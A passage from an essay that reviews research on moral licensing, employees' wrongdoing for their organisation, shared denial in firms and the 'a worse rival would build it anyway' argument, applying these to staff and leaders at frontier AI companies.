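| List and Momeni | Gifts to UNICEF, in one version on the workers' behalf | Calling legible text unreadable; keeping an advance without finishing | More workers cheated |
| Burbano and Chiles, 2018 | Free glasses for children | Reporting calls they had not made; inventing answers for a bonus | Fewer false call reports; no effect on bonus claims |
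| Burbano and Chiles, 2022 | Gifts to the community and environment | Reporting entries they had not made; claiming false bonuses | Slightly fewer workers cheated, mainly after adjustment |

Burbano and Chiles attribute the disagreement to who got credit for the good deed. In their experiments the credit went to the company, so workers had no good deed of their own to excuse cheating and may have felt worse about cheating a decent employer. In the version that produced List and Momeni's clearest result, workers could take credit for the gift themselves. Burbano and Chiles also found that workers who said they volunteered or gave to charity more often were 3 percentage points more likely to skip a website and 4 points more likely to claim a false bonus. They interpret this as people's own good deeds licensing them to cheat. The support is weak because, as they acknowledge, people who lie to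 an employer may also exaggerate their charity.

The tasks also differed in how easily workers could excuse cheating. Some of List and Momeni's scraps were illegible, so a worker could tell herself that a faint one was too hard to read. A worker who reported a phone call she never made had no such excuse. If people cheat mainly when they can still think of themselves as honest, the employer's good works may have made the excuse easier to accept and the lie more uncomfortable. Nobody has tested this by varying the task while keeping the message the same.

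Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. In List and Momeni's study, cheating rose by 3.8 percentage points when the employer took the credit itself (95 per cent confidence interval about −1.3 to 8.9). In the 2022 experiment, the unadjusted effect of the charitable message was −3.2 points (about −7.5 to 1.1). Each result on its own is compatible with no effect.

AI companies tend to give staff a share of the credit for doing good. Google DeepMind's promise that recruits could improve billions of lives is closer to a gift made on workers' behalf than to a company's report of its own generosity. An employee who has pledged half her shares to charity also has a good deed of her own. If credit is what matters, she is at greater risk of moral licensing than someone whose employer merely donates to good causes. The workers in the experiment, however, were transcribing German for $1.20,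 which is very different from deciding when to launch a model.

### Workers who doubt the employer, and workers who expect checks

A company's good works may have a different effect on people who do not believe in them. Burbano and Chiles surveyed about 200 full-time American employees, asking how likely they would be to lie about calls if they worked for an imaginary glasses company. When participants heard that the company gave glasses away, more said they were extremely unlikely to lie, but more also said they were extremely likely to. Those who agreed that the company was doing good said they would lie less, while the rest said they would lie more. The participants who said they were unlikely to lie seemed to be those who would feel bad about lying to such an employer.

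One explanation is that cynics resent a company that boasts about its goodness. But participants judged the company after saying how likely they were to lie, so those who had just admitted that they would probably lie had a reason to decide that the company did not deserve honesty. That judgement would itself be a small rationalisation. Similarly, an employee at an AI company may cut corners because she has lost faith in the mission, or lose faith because she has cut corners.

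In the 2022 experiment, Burbano and Chiles also warned some workers that someone would check the quality of 5 per cent of jobs. The warning reduced false bonus claims from 10.7 to 6.9 per cent. Among the warned workers, statements about the employer's values made little further difference. The warning also reduced the share of workers who thought the employer trusted them, from 78.1 to 72.3 per cent, which may be why the statements had less effect.

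This fits only part of Tenbrunsel and Messick's account. As they would expect, the prospect of checks seems to have weakened people's moral reasons for behaving well. But a weak check did not make behaviour worse, whereas the small fine had. A company that introduces audits may therefore lose some of the benefit of its mission but still gain overall.

### When the work itself seems meaningful

Ong and colleagues proposed that how employees respond to their company doing good depends on whether they find their own work meaningful. They predicted that employees who do would want to help others more, while those who don't would treat the company's good deeds as moral credit that excuses them from helping.

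Their experiment used 240 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half read about Amazon's environmental and relief programmes, and half about its success as a retailer. Some also read a researcher's account of how such workers had helped science, while others read about the extra money and skills a worker had gained. All could then promise part of a possible $50 prize to a housing charity. Among those who had read that their work helped science, reading about Amazon's good works raised the average promise from $11.26 to $16.29. Among those who had read about personal benefits, the average fell from $13.83 to $11.40, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

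Ong and colleagues also surveyed 152 working adults about volunteering and giving, and asked the supervisors of 215 employees how helpful those employees were. Combining all three studies, they estimated a correlation between an employer's social responsibility and employees' helpfulness of 0.128 among people with meaningful work and −0.084 among people without it. These correlations account for about 1.6 and 0.7 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. The evidence for licensing is especially weak, because the confidence interval for the negative correlation ran from −0.159 to −0.001 and none of the three studies found a significant licensing effect on its own.

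Most AI company staff presumably find their work meaningful, so on this account they should tend towards consistency. But Ong and colleagues measured generosity, and a generous engineer can still persuade herself that two weeks of testing are enough and approve a launch too early.

### How much licensing survives correction

Reviews that combine many experiments once made moral licensing look well established. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, covered 91 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, then about 59 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who has just done or recalled something good would behave worse than one who has not. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

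These studies averaged only 81 participants. In an experiment of that size with two equal groups, the observed effect has to reach about 0.44 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.18, every significant result in the expected direction would be more than double the true effect. Journals have tended to prefer significant results, so an average of published studies can be far too high, or can suggest an effect where none exists.

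*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrects the average effect for publication bias. One method reduced it to 0.18 and another to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the same scale as before, these correspond to about 55 and 49 per cent. Such methods can overcorrect, particularly when the original studies differ as much as these do, so the result doesn't prove that licensing doesn't exist. But it does mean that a critic can't infer from a company's noble mission that its staff feel entitled to behave badly.

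Some researchers have looked for licensing in whole companies. Burbano and Chiles cite work by Luo and colleagues, who found that firms that donated more went on to have more oil spills. But a company that expects trouble might give more to protect its reputation, so the donations may not have made anyone careless.

### Doing wrong for the organisation

The workplace experiments on licensing measured how often people cheated their employer. But an employee who hides a bad test result from customers may be trying to help her employer, and the loyalty that stops her from stealing could make this kind of wrongdoing more tempting.

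*When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (Umphress and Bingham, 2011) defines unethical pro-organisational behaviour as action that an employee intends to benefit the organisation or its members, and that violates society's core values, laws or standards of proper conduct. Typical examples are exaggerating a product's quality to customers and withholding unfavourable information about it. The definition excludes fraud for personal profit. It also excludes honest mistakes, because the employee did not mean to do wrong.

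In surveys by Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to act unethically for its benefit, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The surveys recorded what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they would do. Still, the result suggests that an employee who feels she owes the company something may be more likely to mislead others for its sake than one who only shares its values.

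A moral purpose could strengthen this motive. An employee who conceals a fault at an ordinary software company may know that she is protecting sales, but one who thinks her AI company's success will make the world safer can believe that she is protecting everyone, including the customers she misleads. Ashforth and Lange (2016), in *Beware of organizational saints*, warn that strong moral convictions can lead people to pursue good ends by means that others consider harmful. One of their examples is tree-spiking, a tactic attributed to the environmental group Earth First!, in which activists hammer metal spikes into old trees to discourage logging. The spikes can injure loggers. They accept that good people and organisations tend to do good things, so their warning concerns an exception.

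Licensing and pro-organisational wrongdoing would lead the same employee to behave differently. Suppose a tester has spent a year improving a model's safeguards. If she feels licensed, she may skip a tedious test because she has done her share, even if the company gains nothing from it. If she is acting out of loyalty, she will skip the test only when she thinks this helps the company or its cause, and she may work all night to help them. Greater commitment to the mission should make licensing less likely, if Ong and colleagues are right, but it could make wrongdoing out of loyalty more likely. A survey that found committed employees to be honest with their managers would therefore not show that they are honest with regulators.

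### Whether the content of the ethic matters

The content of the moral message seems to matter little for simple lies to an employer. A promise to be honest and a story about free glasses reduced false reports by similar amounts. This is unsurprising, because claiming pay for calls one never made is wrong under almost every ethical outlook.

Release decisions are different, because people with different ethical outlooks disagree about them. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might approve of launching before testers have had the time they were promised if she expects the launch to do more good than harm. Someone who thinks the company owes its testers that time would object regardless of the expected results.

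Judging by results has the advantage that it forces people to think about who might get hurt. The danger is that the answer can depend on a guess. Suppose a release manager values the benefits of an early launch at 15 units and a serious accident at −1,000 units. If she thinks an accident is 2 per cent likely, the launch is worth 15 − 20 = −5, so she should wait. If she thinks it is 1 per cent likely, the launch is worth 15 − 10 = 5, so she should go ahead. Few people could say with confidence which probability was right, and a manager who wants to launch can honestly settle on the lower one. (These figures are invented too.)

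A rule that no model is released until the six-week trials finish leaves less room for such adjustments. She would have to argue that the trials had in effect finished or that this model deserved an exception, and her colleagues would notice. But a strict team could run every required trial on a model whose real danger the trials did not cover, and release it with a clear conscience.

The missions of AI companies mostly name an outcome, such as "benefit to humanity", and leave staff to work out how to reach it. This allows more rationalisation than a list of prohibitions would, but it also allows an employee to object to a harm that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. People can switch between reasoning from outcomes and reasoning from rules as it suits them, as Uhlmann's participants did when they decided whose life to sacrifice. An employee who wants a launch to go ahead might cite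 its benefits if the rules forbid it, or cite its compliance with the rules if the likely results are bad.

Moral words can also come to describe only a procedure. "Safety" may begin as a concern that people will get hurt, then become the name of a department, and finally a box on the launch checklist. An employee who says that a model "passed safety" may mean only that the department signed the form. She is using the mission's vocabulary, but she may have lost sight of the moral question as completely as the managers who faced a small fine. Procedures are still useful, because without a form to sign a busy team might not ask about safety at all. A colleague can find out whether she is thinking about harm or only about the form by asking what harm the tests were meant to detect.

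### A standard that staff can appeal to

The strongest argument that an ethical mission restrains staff is that it gives them a standard by which to object. At a company that says it exists to make AI safe, an engineer who opposes a profitable launch on moral grounds can present her objection as part of her job, whereas at an ordinary company she may seem to be putting her conscience ahead of it. Her manager can't easily dismiss the standard as irrelevant, and has to argue that the launch meets it.

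Employees also learn from a mission what their colleagues claim to care about. The students Abdalla and colleagues studied tended to think that others in their field cared less than they did. An employee whose colleagues have all publicly accepted the same purpose is less likely to make that mistake and has more reason to expect support if she objects. A group that objects together is also harder to ignore.

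Even insincere moral talk can restrain the person who uses it. An executive might talk about safety only to attract recruits, but some of them will believe her and may later hold her to what she said. She then has a selfish reason to keep her word, because she needs these people and they would see her break it.

Employees who want to launch can also appeal to the mission, as both sides did in the invented release decision. The mission restrains them only if it rules something out. If every launch helps humanity by bringing benefits sooner, and every delay helps by reducing risk, the mission rules out neither. The objector is in a much stronger position if the company has said beforehand what would count as failing. For example, if it has said it will not release a model that outside specialists can get to help with a cyberattack, she only needs to show that the specialists succeeded.

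Nobody has run an experiment that would establish how often this happens in AI companies. It would have to compare similar teams with and without a strong mission, and count both the people who objected to a doubtful launch and those who joined in. In the existing experiments, each worker sat alone at a screen, with no colleagues to persuade and no way to challenge the employer. These experiments could show whether a good cause made workers cheat slightly more or less, but not whether it would have helped them stop someone else from doing wrong.

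## How a justification comes to be shared across a company

Unlike those online workers, employees in a real company hear one another's reasons every day. After a few years, many of them may defend the company's launches with the same argument. The company may have hired people who already accepted the argument, or newcomers may have learned it from their colleagues. People who depend on one another may also each have found it easier to ignore the same bad news. An outsider needs to know which of these happened before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

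### Who joins and who stays

Selection can produce agreement without anyone changing her mind. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 employees accept its account of its work and 40 doubt it. If 5 per cent of the believers and 25 per cent of the doubters leave each year, and nobody new arrives, about 54 believers and 23 doubters remain after two years. The believers' share has risen from 60 to about 71 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

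Managers have ordinary business reasons to want employees who share their views. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites work by the economist Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, which makes staff easier to motivate and coordinate.

Anthropic openly selects for commitment. According to Axios' *Scoop*, every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues, and the interview includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. One applicant said the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic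 held culture interviews from its first day, but two former employees told Axios that the share-price question came later. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025.

One Blind user told an interviewer that they would not be happy if the shares went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A company that rejected people for saying this would lose some of its more candid applicants. In another invented example, 40 of 100 candidates would really put the mission first, and all of them say so. Half of the other 60 say so too. If the company considers only these 70, 57 per cent of them mean it, compared with 40 per cent of all the candidates, but the 30 it rejects all told the truth. If the question becomes well known and 54 of the 60 learn to say they would put the mission first, only 43 per cent of those who pass mean it, so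 asking the question hardly helps. Candidates do prepare for interviews, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for practice interviews with engineers from leading AI companies.

Even a sincere answer is a prediction by someone who does not yet own any shares. She may feel differently once she has four years of equity and has bought a house relying on its value. The question also describes one dramatic sacrifice that somebody else has decided on, but most of her own choices will be small, such as whether to ask for another two weeks of testing. Her answer can still show whether she has thought about the conflict and whether she can describe a personal loss without explaining it away. Axios reports that interviewers also ask how the candidate handled a moral quandary. The answer to that is probably better evidence because it concerns something she did, though she chooses which story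 to tell.

The interview may also affect the people who pass it. A new employee has told a colleague that she would accept losing money for the sake of safety, and she knows that her colleagues have all answered a similar question. She can remind them of their answers when a launch is in dispute. But having passed may give her moral credentials when she wants to approve a doubtful launch herself.

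### Learning the company's reasons

Anand, Ashforth and Joshi (2004), in *Business as usual*, asked why people who gave to charity and cared for their children had knowingly taken part in fraud at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Part of their answer is that employees rationalise together and teach their rationalisations to newcomers. Their list of rationalisations includes several of Sykes and Matza's techniques and adds the "metaphor of the ledger", which is close to the idea of moral credit.

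"The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations" describes three routes by which newcomers come to accept a practice they would once have rejected. In cooptation, rewards change a newcomer's attitude. A tester who receives a bonus for each launch may gradually decide that the long trials she used to insist on were excessive. In incrementalism, she starts with something only slightly questionable, such as leaving a minor finding out of a summary, and each later step is close to the one before. In compromise, she gives way to get out of a dilemma. She might approve a short test because the release team promises her a longer one next time, and then have to defend short tests to her own staff.

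This work builds on a model by Ashforth and Anand (2003), who argued that corruption lasts when an organisation makes it routine, its members rationalise it and newcomers learn to accept it. University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* illustrates the model with a pharmacy chain that defrauded Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Medicare was wrongly refusing a tenth of the chain's claims, so an official had staff submit every tenth claim twice. He reasoned that the company was taking only what Medicare owed it. The practice continued long after he left, and the clerk who typed the duplicates did not know the reason for them.

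When a newcomer doubts such a practice, colleagues first encourage her to blame her own naivety, and may praise her loyalty when she goes along with it. If she still objects, they may insult or shun her until she leaves. Socialisation therefore also selects who stays, and an outsider who later interviews the staff will meet only those who came to go along with the practice.

Employees can come to share a justification for dishonesty even when their company did not start out honest. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a firm where deception had been central to commercial success from the beginning and employees accepted lying as part of the job. They found that routine, rationalisation and socialisation had to fit together more closely there than in the cases described in earlier studies of corruption.

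All this research began with conduct that was plainly wrong, but people learn good habits from their colleagues in much the same way. A new tester is also being socialised when experienced testers tell her never to sign a report she has not read. The fact that staff learned an argument at work therefore doesn't count against it. There is more reason for suspicion if they learned it without hearing any objections, or saw colleagues mock someone who raised one. Anand said that what matters inside corrupt groups is whether members accept a rationalisation, whatever its objective merits.

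### When denial spreads

Bénabou set out a mathematical model of why colleagues who already work together might all ignore a warning they have seen, which hiring and teaching do not explain. In the model, each colleague has her own reason to ignore it.

In the model, several people work on a joint project and receive the same news about it, which is good with probability q and otherwise bad. Each then decides whether to put effort into the project (e = 1) or not (e = 0). Effort has a personal cost, c. Person i eventually receives

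Uᵢ = θ × [α × eᵢ + (1 − α) × e₋ᵢ]

Here e₋ᵢ is her colleagues' average effort, and θ is the project's value, which is θH after good news and a lower value, θL, after bad news. The share α measures how much her result depends on her own effort, and 1 − α measures how much it depends on her colleagues' effort.

While she waits for the result, she looks forward to it or dreads it. The model represents this by adding s times the payoff she expects, so the higher s is, the more she cares about being hopeful. After bad news, she can accept it and stop working on the project, or she can deny it, by ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away, and carry on. Denial makes the wait more pleasant but leads her to put effort into a project she ought to drop.

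Her choice depends on what her colleagues do. If θL is below zero, anyone who carries on after bad news does damage, and some of it falls on her. The more colleagues are in denial, the worse the truth is for her and the more she gains by ignoring it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If θL is above zero, her colleagues' misplaced confidence still helps her, so the news is easier to bear and she is more willing to face it. He uses the term "group morale" for shared optimism that is useful.

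For people with a middling s, a group that faces bad news and a group that denies it can both be stable if

(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL)

Shared denial can last when the harm that colleagues in denial do to each member is greater than the chance of bad news multiplied by the difference in value between a good project and a bad one. It can therefore last where people depend heavily on one another, mistakes do serious damage and everyone had good reason to expect success.

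Suppose a project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad. Good news is 80 per cent likely, but the news turns out to be bad. Effort costs 1, α is 0.2 and s is 0.25. (The full model also includes discounting of the future and a possible cost of denial, which this example omits.) The condition holds, because 0.2 × 20 is 4, which is less than 0.8 × 10, or 8.

If an employee and all her colleagues face the news, nobody works and she gets 0. If she alone denies it, her effort takes 1 from her payoff and brings a further loss of 2 (0.2 × 10), while looking forward to a success worth 10 adds 2.5. Her total is −0.5, so she does better to face the news when her colleagues do.

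If all her colleagues deny the bad news, she will lose 8 through their work even if she faces it and stops her own. Dreading that loss takes away another 2, for a total of −10. If she joins them, she loses 1 in effort and eventually another 10, but until then she has some hope. She knows that she tends to remember only good news, so she is no more confident than she was at the start and expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6. Looking forward to that adds 1.5, which brings her total to −9.5, so she now does better to deny the news.

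| | Colleagues face the bad news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −10 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

Everyone would be better off if they all faced the bad news, but nobody gains by being first. Denial also makes good news less enjoyable. In a group that always reports good news, people can't fully trust it even when it is true, so they look forward to an outcome worth 6 instead of 10.

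Bénabou extends the model to managers and their staff. A worker can lose her job because her manager ignored bad news, whereas a worker's misplaced enthusiasm does the manager little harm. The worker's willingness to face the truth therefore depends much more on the manager's than the other way round. If this is right, what a chief executive admits in a company-wide address could affect what employees are prepared to believe about a worrying test result.

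Bénabou's model assumes that people get pleasure or pain from thinking about the future and have some control over what they notice and remember. He wanted to show that denial could spread even if nobody feared the boss or learned anything from a colleague's confidence, so he left out that fear and gave everyone the same information. In another version, he replaced the assumptions about hope and memory with a preference for finding things out late. People still picked up the habit of avoiding information from each other when other people's ignorance increased the risk each person bore.

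In the model, the harm falls on members of the group, which is a more serious limitation for AI companies. This assumption fits an accident that would ruin the company, or a catastrophe that would reach everybody. It fits less well when a release harms strangers and raises the share price. An employee then gets richer from her colleagues' denial, and she has no loss of her own to deny unless she cares enough about the strangers to feel their loss as hers.

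When Bénabou published the model, he wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief at the level of a whole firm or market. He relied on experiments with individuals, and on case studies and official inquiries into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Investigators of a disaster already know that the warnings were right, which can make ignoring them look more wilful than it was. One study he cites avoids part of this problem by looking at private choices. Cheng and colleagues found that mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securitisation were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell when prices fell. Managers who were only repeating the company line would probably not have risked their own money this way. But people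 who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose that career, which could also explain the result.

Bénabou expected collective denial mainly in enterprises with a new and complex technology, good profits in most circumstances and a small chance of disaster, especially if members could not easily leave. Frontier AI companies match much of this description, but so do many firms that never develop collective denial. The resemblance is therefore only a reason to investigate whether it occurs at AI companies.

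### People who see no conflict in their work

Fieldwork in other industries shows how people justify their work once they share a justification. *Whence Paradox?* (Child, 2019) examined fair trade and socially responsible investing, where organisations try to do good and make money at once. Critics and scholars tend to find this paradoxical, but most people who do the work do not. Child argues that they use framing to remove the conflict, by looking at the big picture, engaging with awkward conditions instead of avoiding them, and comparing themselves favourably with others.

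An AI employee could use all three frames. She could say that one doubtful contract matters little compared with the research it funds, that working inside a flawed industry is better than complaining about it, and that her company tests its models for longer than most. However, a fair-trade buyer who says that farmers earn more from her than from ordinary buyers may be right. Child explains how people stop noticing a conflict, but an outsider still has to find out whether a conflict existed.

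People can also agree that their work is good while disagreeing about why. In *Advertising morality* (2018), the sociologists Andrew Cohen and Shai Dromi describe how staff at American advertising agencies keep a sense of moral worth in an occupation that many people look down on. Account managers emphasised caring for their clients, those who made the advertisements emphasised creating something meaningful, and strategists emphasised connecting consumers with brands that suited them. Researchers, sales staff and policy staff at an AI company could divide in a similar way, in which case refuting one group's argument would not make the others less confident.

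Staff may also agree with each other much less than their company's vocabulary suggests. Demers and Gond (2020), in *The moral microfoundations of institutional complexity*, interviewed 52 executives, managers and employees at a Canadian company that extracts oil from sand, which environmental groups had long attacked. For years the company had said that its profits paid for projects that reduced environmental damage. A new chief executive replaced this idea of compensation with one of reconciliation. He made "creating energy for a better world" the company's mission, and it began to describe its people as trusted stewards who would deliver prosperity, social well-being and a healthy environment together.

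Nobody Demers and Gond interviewed questioned the importance of sustainability, but people responded to the new strategy in four ways. Some "sheltered" it from scrutiny, others "solidified" it with evidence that it worked, and a third group weakened it with evidence that it was failing. The most radical critics argued that its aims could not be combined as the company claimed. One manager found it hard to argue that any oil-sands project was good for the environment.

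Sheltering was common at headquarters. One employee, who was helping to introduce the strategy, called sustainability an ambiguous concept, placed it at the "sweet spot" where environmental, social and economic aims meet, and then equated it with being a responsible company. An executive also defined it as responsible development. These definitions are hard to disagree with, since nobody favours irresponsible development, but they leave open what the company would do if a profitable project polluted a river. The term "responsible AI" can work the same way. A sceptical colleague could ask which launch the company would have to cancel to count as responsible.

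The oil company's staff heard one official justification, and some of them argued against it within the company. Their disagreement did not appear in its sustainability reports.

### Conduct without a shared belief

A company may also act recklessly without its staff sharing a delusion. On this view, most people at an AI company hold ordinary opinions about their work and have little power over it. They care about their pay, their colleagues, their families and whether the work is interesting, as people do in other large firms. Few employees of an online shop have firm views about the future of delivery drones, and there is no reason to expect every engineer who maintains an AI company's servers to have them about superintelligence. A company that doubles in size every year or two also hires people faster than it can teach them, and they bring habits from their previous employers.

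Such a company could make a decision that almost all its employees would reject. Its financial losses stop at bankruptcy, so if it followed only its financial interest, it would treat a disaster that destroyed the company as equal to one that also destroyed much else, though its employees would not. But each employee may see only part of the information and may expect the company to replace her if she refuses to help. Nobody has to plan this, because firms divide work and replace leavers for reasons unrelated to silencing anyone. The pharmacy clerk who typed every tenth claim twice did not believe a rationalisation, because nobody had given her one.

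This account explains how a chief executive can warn in public that AI might cause a catastrophe while many of the staff seldom think about it. If the company were in shared denial, we would expect more agreement. The account is less convincing for the senior people who choose the launch date, because they have both the information and the authority. Many staff at frontier companies also joined because of the mission, unlike the employees of an online shop. And someone who has no strong opinion about her work may have avoided forming one, in which case her indifference is a mild form of denial.

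The two accounts lead to different predictions that researchers with access to a company could check.

| What researchers could examine | If staff share a denial | If staff have ordinary views and little power |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous estimates of a launch's risks | Confident and similar, especially among people who depend on one another | Varied, often vague and frequently at odds with the official line |
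| The same estimates after a bad test result | They hardly change | They change, but the launch goes ahead |
| Giving more staff the authority to delay a launch | Few people use it | Delays become more common |
| A new chief executive who talks frankly about risk | Staff become more worried | Decisions may change, but staff opinions change little |

The anonymous estimates would be more reliable if staff were paid for accuracy, which would give them a reason to report what they really expected. Researchers would also have to persuade them that the survey was anonymous. Share sales would be a poorer guide. Enron's employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension savings in company stock, and most never sold it although they could have, which suggests they believed in the business. But an AI employee could think her company dangerous to the world and still expect its shares to rise.

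To separate selection from socialisation, researchers would have to survey people about the company before their first day and again a year later, including those who had left. If the answers of those who stayed had not changed, hiring and departures would explain the agreement among staff. If newcomers began with mixed views and came to agree with their teams, they probably learned the justification at work, though possibly from good evidence.

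Different accounts may also be true of different people in the same company. If ten executives decide when to launch, a denial that only those ten share is enough to produce a reckless launch. Their answers would barely affect the results of a survey of 5,000 employees, so researchers would need to report them separately.

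## The argument that a less careful rival would build it anyway

The worse-rival argument is the claim that it is right to build a dangerous technology because less careful people would otherwise build it. Both executives who choose a launch date and engineers who have no say in it can defend their work this way. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to develop AI anyway "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

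### The argument step by step

Applied to commercial decisions, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever a careful developer does.
2. The outcome will be better if a careful developer is among the leaders.
3. A developer can stay among the leaders only by earning a lot of money and releasing models quickly.
4. A careful developer is therefore right to seek the money and make the releases.

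The premises support only as much revenue and speed as the company needs to stay among the leaders, but the conclusion goes further. A member of the invented release team who relies on this argument would still have to show that the company would fall behind the leaders if it tested for four more weeks. She would also have to weigh the good a careful developer does against the harm it does by joining the race.

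### A defence from someone who took the job

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his reasons for leaving it to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He puts the chance that the technology Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and says that a wiser world would not allow any company to build it yet. He thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, and that "the only viable justifications" depend on the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence instead.

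He still thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also thinks that a safety researcher can do good inside a company that does harm overall, so joining could have been right even if he was wrong about Anthropic.

Carlsmith lists ways the job could distort his judgement. His colleagues might form an echo chamber, he might come to rely on the salary, and equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree and to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall. He does not promise to keep his present opinions, because his new colleagues might persuade him with good arguments.

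He published these views before he started, so outsiders can compare them with what he says later. But nobody can check his comparison between the real industry and an imagined one without Anthropic.

His defence also depends on the absence of an agreement to stop. Carlsmith supports enforceable limits that would keep everyone from building superintelligence until researchers understand it far better, and he thinks Anthropic should support them too. This suggests a test for others who make the worse-rival argument. If they sincerely regret that rivals would go ahead, they should be interested in measures that would stop those rivals. They may have good reasons to oppose a particular measure, such as the risk of giving one government too much power, but if they dismiss every such measure without examining it, they may be using the rivals as an excuse.

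### Whether rivals would build it regardless

An engineer's resignation will not stop AI, and several other companies would carry on if Anthropic closed, but governments and companies acting together might still be able to stop or slow it. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race.

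Some critics argue that the claim was false when Anthropic's founders first acted on it. Dario Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he urged the company to scale up its language models as fast as possible while holding back their release. Google had invented the type of network these models use, but it did not treat language models as urgent until ChatGPT's success alarmed its executives. If the critics are right, people who expected competitors to soon do this work helped create those competitors. It is hard to know whether they are right, because some researchers at Google already wanted to build much larger models and might have persuaded their managers a few years later. Either way, an engineer choosing a job in 2026 has to deal with rivals that now exist.

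Two developers can also each say truthfully that the other would build the technology anyway, even though both would stop if they trusted an agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a race between two developers, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on how large the winner's advantage is and how bad it would be to lose control, both developers may prefer to pause but fear that the other will not. Under other conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, the model implies that the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than when it runs short of chips.

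In September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an agreement of roughly this kind. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he also called for limits on the pace of progress, first among companies in democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably. Praising a proposal does not commit anyone to it, but once competitors say they would be willing to slow down together, each should give a better answer than "the others would build it anyway".

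Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. Only the first reason concerns rivals, whereas Carlsmith, who works for Amodei, thinks nothing except the worse-rival argument could justify trying to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the complaint is fair, Amodei's case depends on the threat from rivals more than he suggests.

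### Whether a careful developer improves the outcome

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a responsible company at the frontier could usefully study the safety of the most capable models, warn others credibly about dangers, lobby for good laws and develop practices for competitors to copy. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar frameworks within about a year. This is fair evidence that competitors copy one another's policies, but much weaker evidence that the copying made anyone safer, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic did so in 2026, when it weakened its commitment to pause.

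Amodei describes another route, through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. His account is plausible, because companies compete hard for researchers, but he has a stake in it. Recruiters at the other companies could confirm or contradict him.

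However, a new competitor may make everyone go faster. Amodei says that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Safety research can have the same effect. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. This made models easier to control, but also helped turn them into products. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of research on controlling models still reduces risk overall.

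The industry's history gives critics some support. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind once Google owned it, and Anthropic's founders later distrusted OpenAI. Each group could argue that the world needed a more careful developer, and each started another competing company.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post about working at AI companies, Remmelt Ellen objected to 80,000 Hours' suggestion that moving faster might keep less cautious projects out of the field. He said staff at the three leading companies were probably all using a similar argument while competing with one another. He also asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had prevented Google from starting new AI projects. If staff at every leading company think their rivals are less careful, some of them must be wrong, although the argument could be sound for more than one company, since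 two can both be more careful than a third.

Ellen and 80,000 Hours also disagree about whether developing AI faster now could be safer later. 80,000 Hours gives a possible reason against delay, which is that if developers hold back while the world keeps making more computer chips, someone might later use all those chips at once and advance very suddenly. Ellen objects that AI companies' purchases encourage manufacturers to make more chips, so restraint by developers would also slow the growth in computing power. How much it would slow depends on how many chips other industries would buy.

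### Whether staying ahead requires this launch

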